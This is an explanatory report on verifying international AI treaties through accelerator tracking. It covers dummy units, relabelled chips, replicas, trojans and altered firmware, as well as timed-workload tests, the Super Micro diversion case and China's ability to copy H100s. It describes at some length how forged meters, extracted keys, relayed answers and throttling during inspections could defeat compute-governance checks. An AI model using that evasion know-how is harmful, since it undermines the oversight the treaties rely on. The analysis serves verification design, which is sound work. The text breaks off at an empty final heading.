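# Counterfeit and Covertly Modified AI Accelerators in Treaty Verification

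## What an inspector must confirm about a declared chip

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would limit how much computation a country may use to train AI models, and would enforce the limit by tracking AI accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. If a state under such an agreement declares 100,000 accelerators at one site, an inspector from a rival government or an international body must confirm that the accelerators there are the ones on the list and that they behave as the parties agreed. The inspector may find 12,500 running servers with eight accelerators in each, and every serial number the inspector reads may match the list, but these observations don't establish either point. Each accelerator in a working server sits under a heat sink, so a visitor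 can see mostly metal and a label.

### Why agreements count chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators, which are expensive, come from a handful of factories, and cannot be copied over a network like data or code. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch, whereas a covert site may be hard to find and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

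*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and require every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators to be in a declared facility. Each state would submit a register of the location, type and quantity of its accelerators, with serial numbers or other identifiers where they exist, and update it at least every 90 days. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would also begin with unique identifiers and a registry.

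"Declared" means only self-reported, as in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), so someone still has to check what was declared.

The draft treaty's figures show how few missing chips could matter. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. If the work divides cleanly, 1,600 H100s, or 1.6 per cent of the register in the example, would need about a week. A state that wanted to compete with the leading developers would need far more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts a frontier training cluster at more than 100,000 H100s. Depending on where the treaty sets its limit, the inspector may therefore be looking for a small diversion of chips or for large-scale fraud.

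### Governance functions

Counting a state's chips shows how much computing it could do. Many proposals rely on the hardware itself to monitor what the state does with its chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe several governance functions, which are chip features that an agreement depends on, and explain how each can fail.

To produce a usage log, a meter on the chip counts clock cycles or some other sign of work. The chip signs the count with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that chip. The signature doesn't show that the meter counted correctly, so if someone has altered the meter, the inspector receives a false count with a valid signature.

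An inspector can also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a challenge. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the signer within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But this locates whichever device holds the signing key, which may not be the declared chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes an attack in which someone with physical access extracts the key and leaves a decoy to answer the challenges while the real chip goes elsewhere.

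A licence check also restricts the chip, which runs at full capacity only while it has a digital permit. Each permit covers a fixed amount of computing and is tied to one device number. An owner who can rewrite device numbers can use one permit on many chips, and an owner who can bypass the circuit that slows unlicensed chips doesn't need a permit at all.

Most of this has yet to be built. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H100 has no sealed usage log and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge its counters. Location checks are further along. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports a rudimentary prototype on H100s and a version from Nvidia that should first appear on its later Blackwell chips. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues gave two to five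 more years of development as the most relevant estimate for on-chip functions that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

### From design to rack

The compute die is the central part of an accelerator. In the H100, it is a piece of silicon roughly three centimetres across. It holds thousands of small arithmetic lanes and the tensor units, which multiply matrices. Stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory, sit beside it and hold 80 gigabytes in an H100. The compute die and memory are mounted on an interposer, a thin slab with fine wiring that connects them, and all of these parts are enclosed in one package. The board underneath supplies power and connects the package to the host computer and other accelerators. Firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls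 the chip, is usually stored in a small memory chip on the board. Meters, keys and device numbers mostly belong on the compute die, but firmware often determines how the chip uses them.

Engineers first describe the circuit in specialised code, which software turns into a layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Someone who can edit the code or the layout file can put a change into every chip of a production run. The foundry, the factory that makes the chips, then has a set of masks made, which are plates that carry the pattern of each layer. A change made at this stage would not appear in the designer's files. The foundry then prints the layers one after another onto a wafer, a disc of silicon that yields about sixty dies of the H100's size.

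The foundry, which for most of the world's advanced AI chips is TSMC in Taiwan, tests the dies while they are still on the wafer and burns an identifier into each. According to nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, this number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, and an inspector can read it through test pins on the board without opening the package. A packaging plant then mounts the die on the interposer with its memory, and could mount a different die under the same lid. An assembly plant adds the board and loads the firmware, and could load different firmware instead. The accelerator is then shipped, stored and installed in a rack, and at any of these stages a cheater with access and a plausible replacement could swap it without knowing anything about chip design.

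The MIRI draft would place monitors at the production of memory and logic dies, and at testing, packaging and assembly. This monitoring starts at fabrication, after the design and layout file have been made. If someone had altered either one, the resulting chip would look ordinary at every monitored step. Catching the change requires comparing the finished silicon with the agreed design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

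### Five forms of substitution

A state that cheats on an agreement while staying in it will spend heavily to defeat the checks but does not want to get caught. O'Gara and colleagues, following earlier work, call this a covertly adversarial setting. Substitution, which means putting something false or altered in place of a declared unit, suits such a state because the paperwork stays in order. It can take five forms.

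A **dummy** is a non-working object that looks like the declared unit. It frees a whole accelerator for use elsewhere at almost no cost. US prosecutors allege that smugglers staged non-working server replicas for inspectors in the 2026 Super Micro case. Dead accelerators would make excellent dummies because they have the right package and markings. That is one reason to welcome a clause in the MIRI draft that counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction.

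A **relabelled weaker or older chip** draws power, gets warm and runs software, so it passes a quick check that would expose a dummy. The state gains the difference in computing power between the chip it removes and the one it leaves. Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion half-precision operations a second and the H100 performs 989 trillion, so a state that replaces an H100 with an A100 gives up about a third of the computing power it frees.

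A **working replica** is a chip that a state manufactures to pass as the declared model. It also frees the genuine unit, but a state able to build a replica that runs as fast as the original could hide the replica instead and leave the original in place. Replicas therefore make sense mainly if they are cheaper or slower than the genuine chip, or if they lack its governance functions.

An **altered chip** stays in the rack and does the forbidden work there. It contains a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change to its circuit, which might make the meter undercount or let the chip run without a licence. Because the chip never leaves the site, counting chips will not reveal the problem. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if an agreement caps cluster size by restricting the links between accelerators, even a few compromised devices could carry training data between groups that are supposed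 to be separate.

**Altered firmware or an altered board** serves the same purpose without a foundry. The firmware might reset a usage counter each night, or an extra component on the board might feed the chip a false power or clock reading. These changes cost less than a trojan, and the owner can often undo them before a visit. A trojan is harder to arrange because it is permanent, but the evidence stays in the chip for anyone able to find it.

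In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) distinguishes inspections for diversion from inspections for tampering. To detect diversion, inspectors pick identifiers at random from the register and ask the operator to produce those chips. To detect tampering, they pick chips at random and examine each for changes. The distinction is useful, but detecting diversion also requires inspectors to tell whether the chip produced is real or fake.

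### Model, individual and circuit

Tests of authenticity answer three different questions, and a good answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to all of them.

An inspector must confirm that the chip is the declared model, and performance is the natural evidence. Monfared and colleagues time large matrix multiplications, which run quickly only on real tensor units, and use memory tests that slow down when the data does not fit in the accelerator's own memory. An old chip with a new label would perform poorly on such tests. The tests would not distinguish one H100 from another, since both would pass.

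An inspector must confirm that the chip is the same individual chip that was registered. If inspectors check only the model, a state can show the same thousand genuine H100s at one site on Monday and at another on Thursday. To tell chips of the same model apart, inspectors need something unique to each one, either a secret key or a fingerprint, which is a measurement of the small accidental differences between chips of the same design. Tee and Happel propose recording these fingerprints before the chips go on sale.

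An inspector must confirm that the chip's circuit is the agreed one. A chip can match its entry in the register and still contain a trojan if someone altered it before enrolment, when its identity was first recorded. Every later identity check will then succeed, because the altered chip is the registered one. The inspector must also check the board and the firmware, or the check will miss the easiest alterations. Baker calls this property "integrity", meaning that the chip has the features the agreement requires and nobody has tampered with them.

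For the purposes of a treaty, a declared unit is genuine if the answer to all three questions is yes, regardless of who made it. A chip from the inspected state's own foundry is genuine if it matches the design the parties accepted. If someone has altered the meter on an accelerator from Nvidia's own supply chain, that accelerator is not genuine.

| Form of substitution | Declared model? | Registered individual? | Agreed circuit, board and firmware? |
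|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | No | No, unless it is the registered unit, now dead | No |
| Relabelled weaker or older chip | No | No | No |
| Working replica | May pass | No | Possibly, if the copy is exact |
| Altered silicon | Yes | Yes, if altered before enrolment | No |
| Altered firmware or board | Yes | Yes | Dies yes, the rest no |

### Why serial numbers are not enough

Any of the five can carry the right serial number. Avellar and Grunewald, writing about US export controls, propose that inspectors read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, but they concede that a cheater may be able to forge the numbers on both chips and racks. They add that an owner who must send a chip in for examination could move the identifier from one chip to another or submit a replica with the correct identifier.

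The serial number that the foundry burns into the die is a much better identifier than a sticker. It is stored in fuses that can only go from intact to blown, so an attacker can spoil the number but, as nacicankaya explains, cannot change it to a chosen value without physically rebuilding the circuit. However, a state with its own foundry can burn any number into its own dies. Anyone with an adapter and access to the board can also read a genuine chip's number, and a replica could return the same one. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers only for screening, with attestation as the stronger confirmation. In attestation, the inspector has the chip powered on, and the chip must produce a signature with a key that no other chip should hold.

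## Dummy units and swapped labels

US prosecutors say that smugglers used dummy units and moved serial-number stickers to hide the diversion of servers containing Nvidia accelerators. The case concerns export controls, but the inspectors had much the same job as treaty inspectors. They had to confirm that the machines on a list were still where the owner said they were.

### The Super Micro case

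On 19 March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who ran the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they used a Southeast Asian company as a front to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, with false papers that named the company as the final user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the licence that US law requires, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

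As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor, managed access during audits, and helped produce false leases suggesting the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Super Micro's chief executive has argued that the defendants deceived the company too.

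The real servers were already gone, so the group allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, some of which were in place for a company audit in August 2025. A news report excerpted in Law in Action's *For the Love of Motherland* describes messages about bringing in 100 people, including forklift operators, to help with the staging. For one audit, the group allegedly sent photographs of the replicas to a company auditor, who was away from the site being entertained at the buyer's expense.

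In December 2025 the US Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules, inspected the purchases itself. Before the visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked everything in Super Micro packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed them at work. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The Justice Department calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the officer was deceived.

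Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. No trial has yet tested the prosecutors' account of what Liaw and Chang did.

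In one related case, Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over exports of newer B300 servers. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China and another 56 were stopped in Taiwan. The rules required company staff to visit any customer buying more than eight such servers.

### What a visual check can miss

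The preparations for the December visit suggest that the group expected the officer to check the number of boxes, the labels, the serial numbers and perhaps the outside of a machine. The dummies could pass these checks but could not start. If the officer had picked a few boxes and asked a technician to plug in the servers, the officer would probably have discovered the fraud within the hour. This test needs little more than a technician and a suitable power supply.

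The cover story made the test easy to skip, because nobody expects a server in storage to be running. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem with spare accelerators and new ones awaiting installation. They would need the right to choose stored units themselves and have them switched on, and they could not accept photographs in place of a visit.

Fakes that only have to pass a visual inspection can cost very little. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (June 2026) describes a counterfeit RTX 4090, an Nvidia consumer graphics card, that a Chinese hardware dealer bought second-hand for 1,500 yuan (about $221). The main chip was a piece of plastic with the correct model number on it, and the memory chips were also fake. The dealer noticed a wrong typeface, a missing QR code and a date code for 2030. A state would be unlikely to make those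 mistakes, and in a working server the heat sink would cover the markings anyway. TechSpot also mentions a technician who received four RTX 4090s for repair and found dies from older, weaker models in three of them.

### From the scales to the power switch

Comparing a server's weight with that of a genuine one takes a few minutes and reveals an empty case, but a forger can add a block of metal to match the weight. An X-ray image is harder to fake. X-rays pass easily through silicon but much less easily through solder and copper, so an image of a real accelerator shows dense, regular grids of solder joints under the compute die and the memory stacks, which a piece of plastic glued to a board would lack. The heat sink obscures the image, so the inspector may have to remove it.

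A dead accelerator passes both tests, and large data centres routinely accumulate failed units. Switching the units on exposes the dead ones, but only if the inspector checks more than whether they appear to be running. Fans, indicator lights and a heating element costing a few dollars can imitate a busy server's noise, warmth and power draw.

The next step is to query the device with standard management software, which reads out the accelerator's model name, serial number, memory size and firmware version. The accelerator's firmware supplies these values and a driver on the host computer passes them on, so a state that controls either one can change them to match the register. An inspector who connects the accelerator to a trusted host no longer has to trust the state's driver but still depends on the firmware, which is one reason to prefer a signed reply.

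### Timed workloads

Computing power is harder to fake than a line of text, so an inspector can test the unit by giving it a problem that nobody could have prepared for, checking the answer and timing the reply. Monfared and colleagues built four such tests to find out whether an untrusted GPU on an untrusted host was busy with other work. They ran the tests on the H100 and on the T4, a smaller and older Nvidia data-centre GPU. The same measurements help to show whether an accelerator is the declared model.

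One test uses matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training. On the H100, the researchers used square matrices with 32,768 rows. Multiplying two of them in the ordinary way takes 2 × 32,768³, or about 7 × 10^13, operations. At peak speed, an H100 needs about 71 milliseconds and an A100 about 226. Real chips run below their peak, but a gap that large would still reveal an A100 labeled as an H100.

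The inspector can check whether C is the product of A and B without repeating the multiplication, by picking a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, each round reveals the error with a probability of at least one half. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, which together miss an error with a probability of at most 1 in 32. The check takes about two thousand times less arithmetic than the multiplication. Because chips round their results, the inspector must tolerate small differences, but a loose tolerance would let a slower chip save time by calculating less precisely.

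Another test is a guessing puzzle like the one used in Bitcoin mining. The unit tries inputs to a hash function, which scrambles any input into a number of fixed length, until the output falls below a target. If each guess succeeds with probability p, the unit needs 1/p guesses on average, but a single run may take far fewer. In 1,000 runs on a T4, solving times followed the expected exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation is as large as the average. A single fast answer therefore proves little, and even an average over 100 puzzles has an uncertainty of about 10 per cent.

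A delay test removes most of the luck involved in the guessing puzzle. The unit repeatedly squares a large number, and each step uses the result of the previous one, so extra arithmetic lanes cannot speed up a single chain. Monfared and colleagues ran 256 chains in parallel on the T4. The times clustered far more tightly than those of the guessing puzzle and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. But this test uses the general arithmetic lanes, not the tensor units, which perform most AI computation.

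The memory test had the clearest result. The researchers filled 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes with incompressible random data. At an unpredictable moment, the challenger sent a fresh random number, and the GPU had to compute a hash that drew on the stored data in an unpredictable order. In 550 measurements, replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data sat in the host's memory instead of the GPU's own. The researchers could still tell the two cases apart when they loaded the data in advance to speed up the reply. A card with 24 gigabytes would fail this test. The larger version of the A100 also has 80 gigabytes, so an inspector would need the matrix test as well to rule it out.

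Rounding errors offer a further clue to a GPU's model. Each model adds numbers in a slightly different order, so a fixed calculation produces a pattern of tiny errors specific to that model. Monfared and colleagues propose mixing this pattern into the memory test. A different chip could imitate the errors in software, but the extra work would slow its reply.

None of this is a finished inspection method yet. Monfared and colleagues did not set formal pass marks or measure how often a test would pass a wrong unit (false accepts) or fail a right one (false rejects). They describe their results as statistical indicators, not proof.

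### Why a benchmark gives a floor and not a ceiling

If a task needs W operations and the correct answer arrives after t seconds, whatever produced the answer averaged at least W/t operations per second. This doesn't establish the hardware's top speed, because a fast chip can finish early and wait before answering. Timed workloads can therefore detect units that are weaker than declared, such as dummies and relabelled older chips, but not units that are stronger.

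A state could exploit this by declaring 100,000 A100s and installing H100s. During a test, each H100 would respond at the speed of an A100, 312 trillion operations a second, leaving another 677 trillion undetected. Every unit would pass, and the site's hidden capacity would equal about 68,000 H100s.

The same problem affects licence checks. Suppose an agreement requires chips to run at a tenth of their normal speed without a valid permit. The inspector withdraws the permit and runs a timed workload, which takes ten times as long as before. A compliant chip would do this, but so would an altered chip that slows down only when an inspector is present. A longer or harder workload would not help, since the owner can slow the chip for that too. Evidence of an upper limit on the chip's speed has to come from something the owner cannot reduce during a visit, such as the amount of silicon in the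 package or the capacity of the site's power supply.

### Answers from another machine

The floor applies to whichever machine did the work, which may not be the one in front of the inspector. A challenge can be as short as a random number from which the unit generates the matrices, and the reply can be a single hash, so a dummy with a cheap network chip could forward the challenge to a real H100 and pass back the answer. Monfared and colleagues accept this gap. Their rounding test is meant to rule out help from a different model of GPU, but not from an identical one.

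Timing rarely reveals that a dummy unit is passing its task to a helper elsewhere. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a helper 1,000 kilometres away adds roughly 10 milliseconds to a task that takes 71, and a helper in the next room adds almost no delay. To catch the distant helper, the inspector would have to fail any unit that ran 14 per cent slow, which might include some genuine units. A longer task makes the delay harder to detect, because it stays at 10 milliseconds while the total time grows.

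The helper may be in the same server. A server usually has eight accelerators joined by fast links, so one genuine unit could compute the answers for seven dummies if the inspector tested them in turn. Giving all eight a different problem at the same time prevents this, since a single accelerator would take eight times as long. An inspector could test a whole site this way, but the genuine accelerators that the dummies replaced could still compute the answers from another location, and the state would lose only a few minutes of its secret work.

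To ensure that the computing power answering the challenge is inside the server, the inspector has to disconnect every data cable, attach a trusted host and a metered power supply, and shield the machine from radio signals. Isolating a server this way takes it out of service and requires hours of skilled work, so inspectors could do it only for a sample of servers.

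## Whether a state with its own fabs could build a working replica

Timed workloads in an isolated server would expose dummies and relabelled old chips, so a state that expects such tests would need a working replica. Whether it could make one depends mainly on who designed the declared chip. If the chip was designed and made abroad, such as an Nvidia H100 in a Chinese data centre, the state has to copy it. If the state designed and made the chip itself, it can make more of the same chip, or make a second version of the masks and produce a slightly different one.

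China is the obvious example of both cases. It has Nvidia accelerators, Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and a domestic foundry, SMIC. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as the country's only foundry in the 7 nm class. Labels such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" name generations of manufacturing process, not measurements of anything on the chip. A smaller number means the foundry can fit more transistors, the switches that make up a circuit, into each square millimetre.

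### Recovering a foreign design

Anyone who buys a chip can take it apart. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis dissected the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. The team used images of the die and of thin slices under an electron microscope to map the main blocks, measure the standard cells (the small logic blocks repeated across the layout) and work out how SMIC prints its finest wiring. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* goes further and reconstructs the sequence of manufacturing steps.

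This work shows how SMIC builds its chips, and a lab can learn that from slices a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. A state copying a chip needs the whole circuit, including what every transistor connects to. The Kirin has 14 wiring layers. If an H100 has the same number, photographing all of them at 5 nanometres per pixel would take about 450 trillion pixels, or somewhat fewer because the upper layers have coarser wires. One microscope recording 10 million pixels a second would need about 17 months, so a state with 20 could finish in a month. Interpreting the pictures is harder. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so software that misread one in a million would leave 80,000 mistakes in the copied circuit.

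A copier who stole the code Nvidia's engineers wrote to describe the chip would avoid most of this work. A stolen layout file would help less, because its shapes follow the rules of TSMC's factory. Even processes of similar density differ. Ahmad and Wagner measured standard cells 228 nanometres high in SMIC's N+3, its best process in mass production, and 240 nanometres high in TSMC's N6. One of the lower wiring layers is a third tighter in N+3. The copier would have to redraw the whole layout for SMIC's rules and check that signals still arrive on time.

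The state also needs design software for that job. Huawei has no access to the leading American design tools, but Ahmad and Wagner point out that it has shipped several phone processors designed with domestic tools. They found only one type of standard cell in the Kirin, whereas TSMC's N6 also offers a larger, faster type for the parts of a circuit that limit its speed. A copy built only from the slower cells might not reach the original's clock rate.

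### Fitting 80 billion transistors on a die

The H100's compute die has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, according to NVIDIA (2022), or 98 million per square millimetre. TSMC makes it on its 4N process, part of the 5 nm family. The older A100, made on TSMC's 7 nm process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres by NVIDIA's figures, or 66 million per square millimetre. At the A100's density, 80 billion transistors would fill about 1,220 square millimetres.

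A die with as many transistors as the H100, at the A100's density, would be too large for any foundry to print in one piece by the usual method. A lithography machine shines light through a mask onto one rectangle of the wafer at a time. *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024) gives the standard rectangle as 26 by 33 millimetres, which limits a die to 858 square millimetres. A die of that size at the A100's density would hold about 56 billion transistors, 70 per cent of the H100's total.

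SMIC can now exceed the A100's transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre of standard cells, slightly more than TSMC's N6 at 107.7 million. These figures describe closely packed logic and overstate the density of a finished chip, so comparing the densities of two processes gives a fairer estimate of a copied H100's size. Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC's next process, N+4, to reach about 138 million, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process. If the H100's 4N process has roughly that density too, a copy on N+3 would need 138/113.4 times the H100's area, or about 990 square millimetres.

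| Process for an H100-class die | Millions of transistors per mm² on the finished chip | Area for 80 billion transistors | Fits in one exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 4N (the genuine H100) | 98 | 814 mm² | Yes |
| 7 nm class, at the A100's density | 66 | 1,220 mm² | No |
| SMIC N+3 (estimate) | 81 | 990 mm² | No |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate, not yet in production) | 98 | 814 mm² | Yes |

The copier could trim the design by leaving out its spare parts. The full H100 die has 144 processing blocks and 60 megabytes of cache, while the version for large servers uses 132 blocks and 50 megabytes. This might bring an N+3 copy down to around the limit. But designers include these spares so that a die with a few defects can still be sold, and SMIC would have more defects to work around than TSMC.

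The copier would more probably split the circuit across two dies or accept a slower chip. Anyone who removed the heat sink would see the two dies, and an X-ray would show two separate grids of solder joints where a genuine H100 has one. An A100 would be easier to copy because it already fits in one exposure at 7 nm density. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* mentions a belief that SMIC's earlier N+2 process closely copies the TSMC process used for the A100.

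### Chinese production in late 2026

SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, matters as much as its density, but SMIC does not publish it. As an illustration, the research institute Epoch AI assumes a 70 per cent yield for Huawei's phone processors, whose dies measure 137 square millimetres. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

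A wafer with room for about sixty dies of the H100's size would then yield seven or eight good ones. Splitting an N+3 copy into two dies of 495 square millimetres each would raise the yield to about 28 per cent and produce roughly 15 pairs per wafer. SMIC would have to process about 6,500 wafers to make 100,000 replicas, before packaging losses. It has little spare capacity. James reports that SMIC ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, although that figure covers all its products, not only the advanced ones.

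Huawei's own designs reflect the same constraint. The Ascend 910C, its best accelerator of 2025, has two compute dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei reduced the dies to about 400 square millimetres for the Ascend 950 of 2026. Epoch AI thinks this was probably because Huawei could no longer rely on TSMC's dies and had to use SMIC's. The 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends of all types in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia will ship.

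High-bandwidth memory is scarcer than compute dies. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC, the two Chinese producers, will supply enough in 2026 for only about 240,000 of the Ascend 950 chips that use it, at 96 gigabytes each. Fitting 100,000 H100 replicas with 80 gigabytes each would use about a third of that supply. Those Ascend chips reach a memory speed of 4 terabytes a second, compared with about 3 for the five stacks in a server H100, so speed isn't the difficulty.

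Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on this memory took effect. Most of the Samsung stacks in the stockpile are an older type with 16 gigabytes each. Five of them would match the memory of the plug-in card version of the H100, which uses that type, so for a while China had suitable parts for copying that version. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

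The packaging plant has to mount the dies and memory on an interposer. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that no supplier matches TSMC's scale or yield in the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators use. Epoch AI nonetheless counts packaging among China's strengths, because firms such as JCET and Tongfu have done it for foreign customers for decades. Huawei's accelerators already combine two compute dies with memory, and a two-die copy of the H100 would contain less compute silicon than the 910C. Packaging would add cost and yield losses, but it is unlikely to stop the project.

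Lithography is the slowest of these limits to change. The finest patterns normally require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. SMIC instead uses an older lithography technology and patterns its densest layers in several passes, which creates more opportunities for error. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements for ASML's machines until after 2030, and expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nm at best until then.

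### Matching power, speed and firmware

A replica with the right number of transistors could still run too hot. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that N+3's efficiency has not kept up with its density. Ahmad and Wagner measured a power draw of about 4.5 watts for the fastest core in the Kirin 9030. A core in Apple's M1, a 2020 chip made on TSMC's 5 nm process, is 57 per cent faster at similar power. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better core design, so the comparison overstates how much efficiency a faithful copy would lose. Still, an inspector with a metered power supply could look for a unit that performs like an H100 but draws noticeably more power.

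The copier could lower power use by running more circuits at a slower clock rate if there were room for them, but on N+3 even the original circuit doesn't fit on one die.

Signed firmware is a limited obstacle to building a replica. A vendor signs firmware so that its chips will reject altered code, but the chip performs that check, and a copier decides what its own chip checks. If the copied circuits respond to the firmware as the originals do, the replica can run the vendor's firmware unchanged, or run an altered version if the copier leaves out the signature check. To use any encrypted part of the firmware, the copier would need a decryption key from inside a genuine chip. The design would not give the copier a unit's private attestation key either, because each chip has a different one.

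The replica must also behave like the original when an inspector's software runs on it. It has to run the same machine instructions and round its sums in the same order, or the rounding test that Monfared and colleagues propose could expose it. A state could design a new chip to do this without copying Nvidia's transistors, but its engineers would first have to learn the original's undocumented behaviour in detail.

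### How far away a full copy is

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that frontier AI chips cannot be produced covertly today because the factories are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for some years. The argument is persuasive for a state with no fabs, but China could make replicas in a publicly known factory, among ordinary phone processors, unless inspectors were monitoring its output. SMIC is also unlikely to remain the only Chinese foundry that could do this. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed it to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong.

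The better argument against replicas is that each new Nvidia generation is harder to copy. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has 6.75 times the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 in Epoch AI's comparison of low-precision arithmetic. Blackwell has two compute dies, each near the size limit, so a copy on N+3 would need at least three. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a TSMC process with about twice N+3's density. Epoch AI expects the speed ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027 and Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Until then, any copy of a current Nvidia chip would be slower, much larger or both.

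Huawei also admits that it cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It has reduced the number of chips in its planned Atlas 960 system from 15,488 to 4,096, which experts in a Taiwanese news report blame on limited production capacity and memory (三立新聞網, 2026, *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水*). At the defect rate assumed above, the wafers for one H100 replica could have produced about 1.6 Ascend 950s, so a state would need a strong reason to want the disguise.

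Others see the gap closing. In *China's chip push gains momentum*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, Ma (2026) points to new memory chips from CXMT and to the Ascend 960DT, which Huawei now promises for early 2027, three quarters ahead of its first target. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the chip with 288 gigabytes of memory running at 9.6 terabytes a second, about three times as fast as the H100's. Epoch AI reports that the roadmap doubles arithmetic performance with each of the next two generations, so the 960 should match the H100 on paper. These are a manufacturer's plans, and the *Global Times* has an interest in presenting them favourably, but Epoch AI considers the early part of the roadmap credible enough to model.

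These positions are compatible because they concern different declared chips. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and China should be able to match its raw speed about five years later. The N+4 process, which Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to use when it arrives in late 2028, could also remove the size mismatch by allowing a copied H100 to fit on one die of the right dimensions. Large dies would still have poor yields. Replicas are therefore a realistic worry for accelerators that have been in service for five years or more, but a remote one for the newest models, which have most of the computing power.

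Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, which could also let a copy with larger circuits fit within the outline of a single die. But the first stacked Ascend is not due until 2030, and both dies in a stack must work. Epoch AI calculates that about 1 per cent of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would succeed at the defect rate in its example.

### Passing a short test

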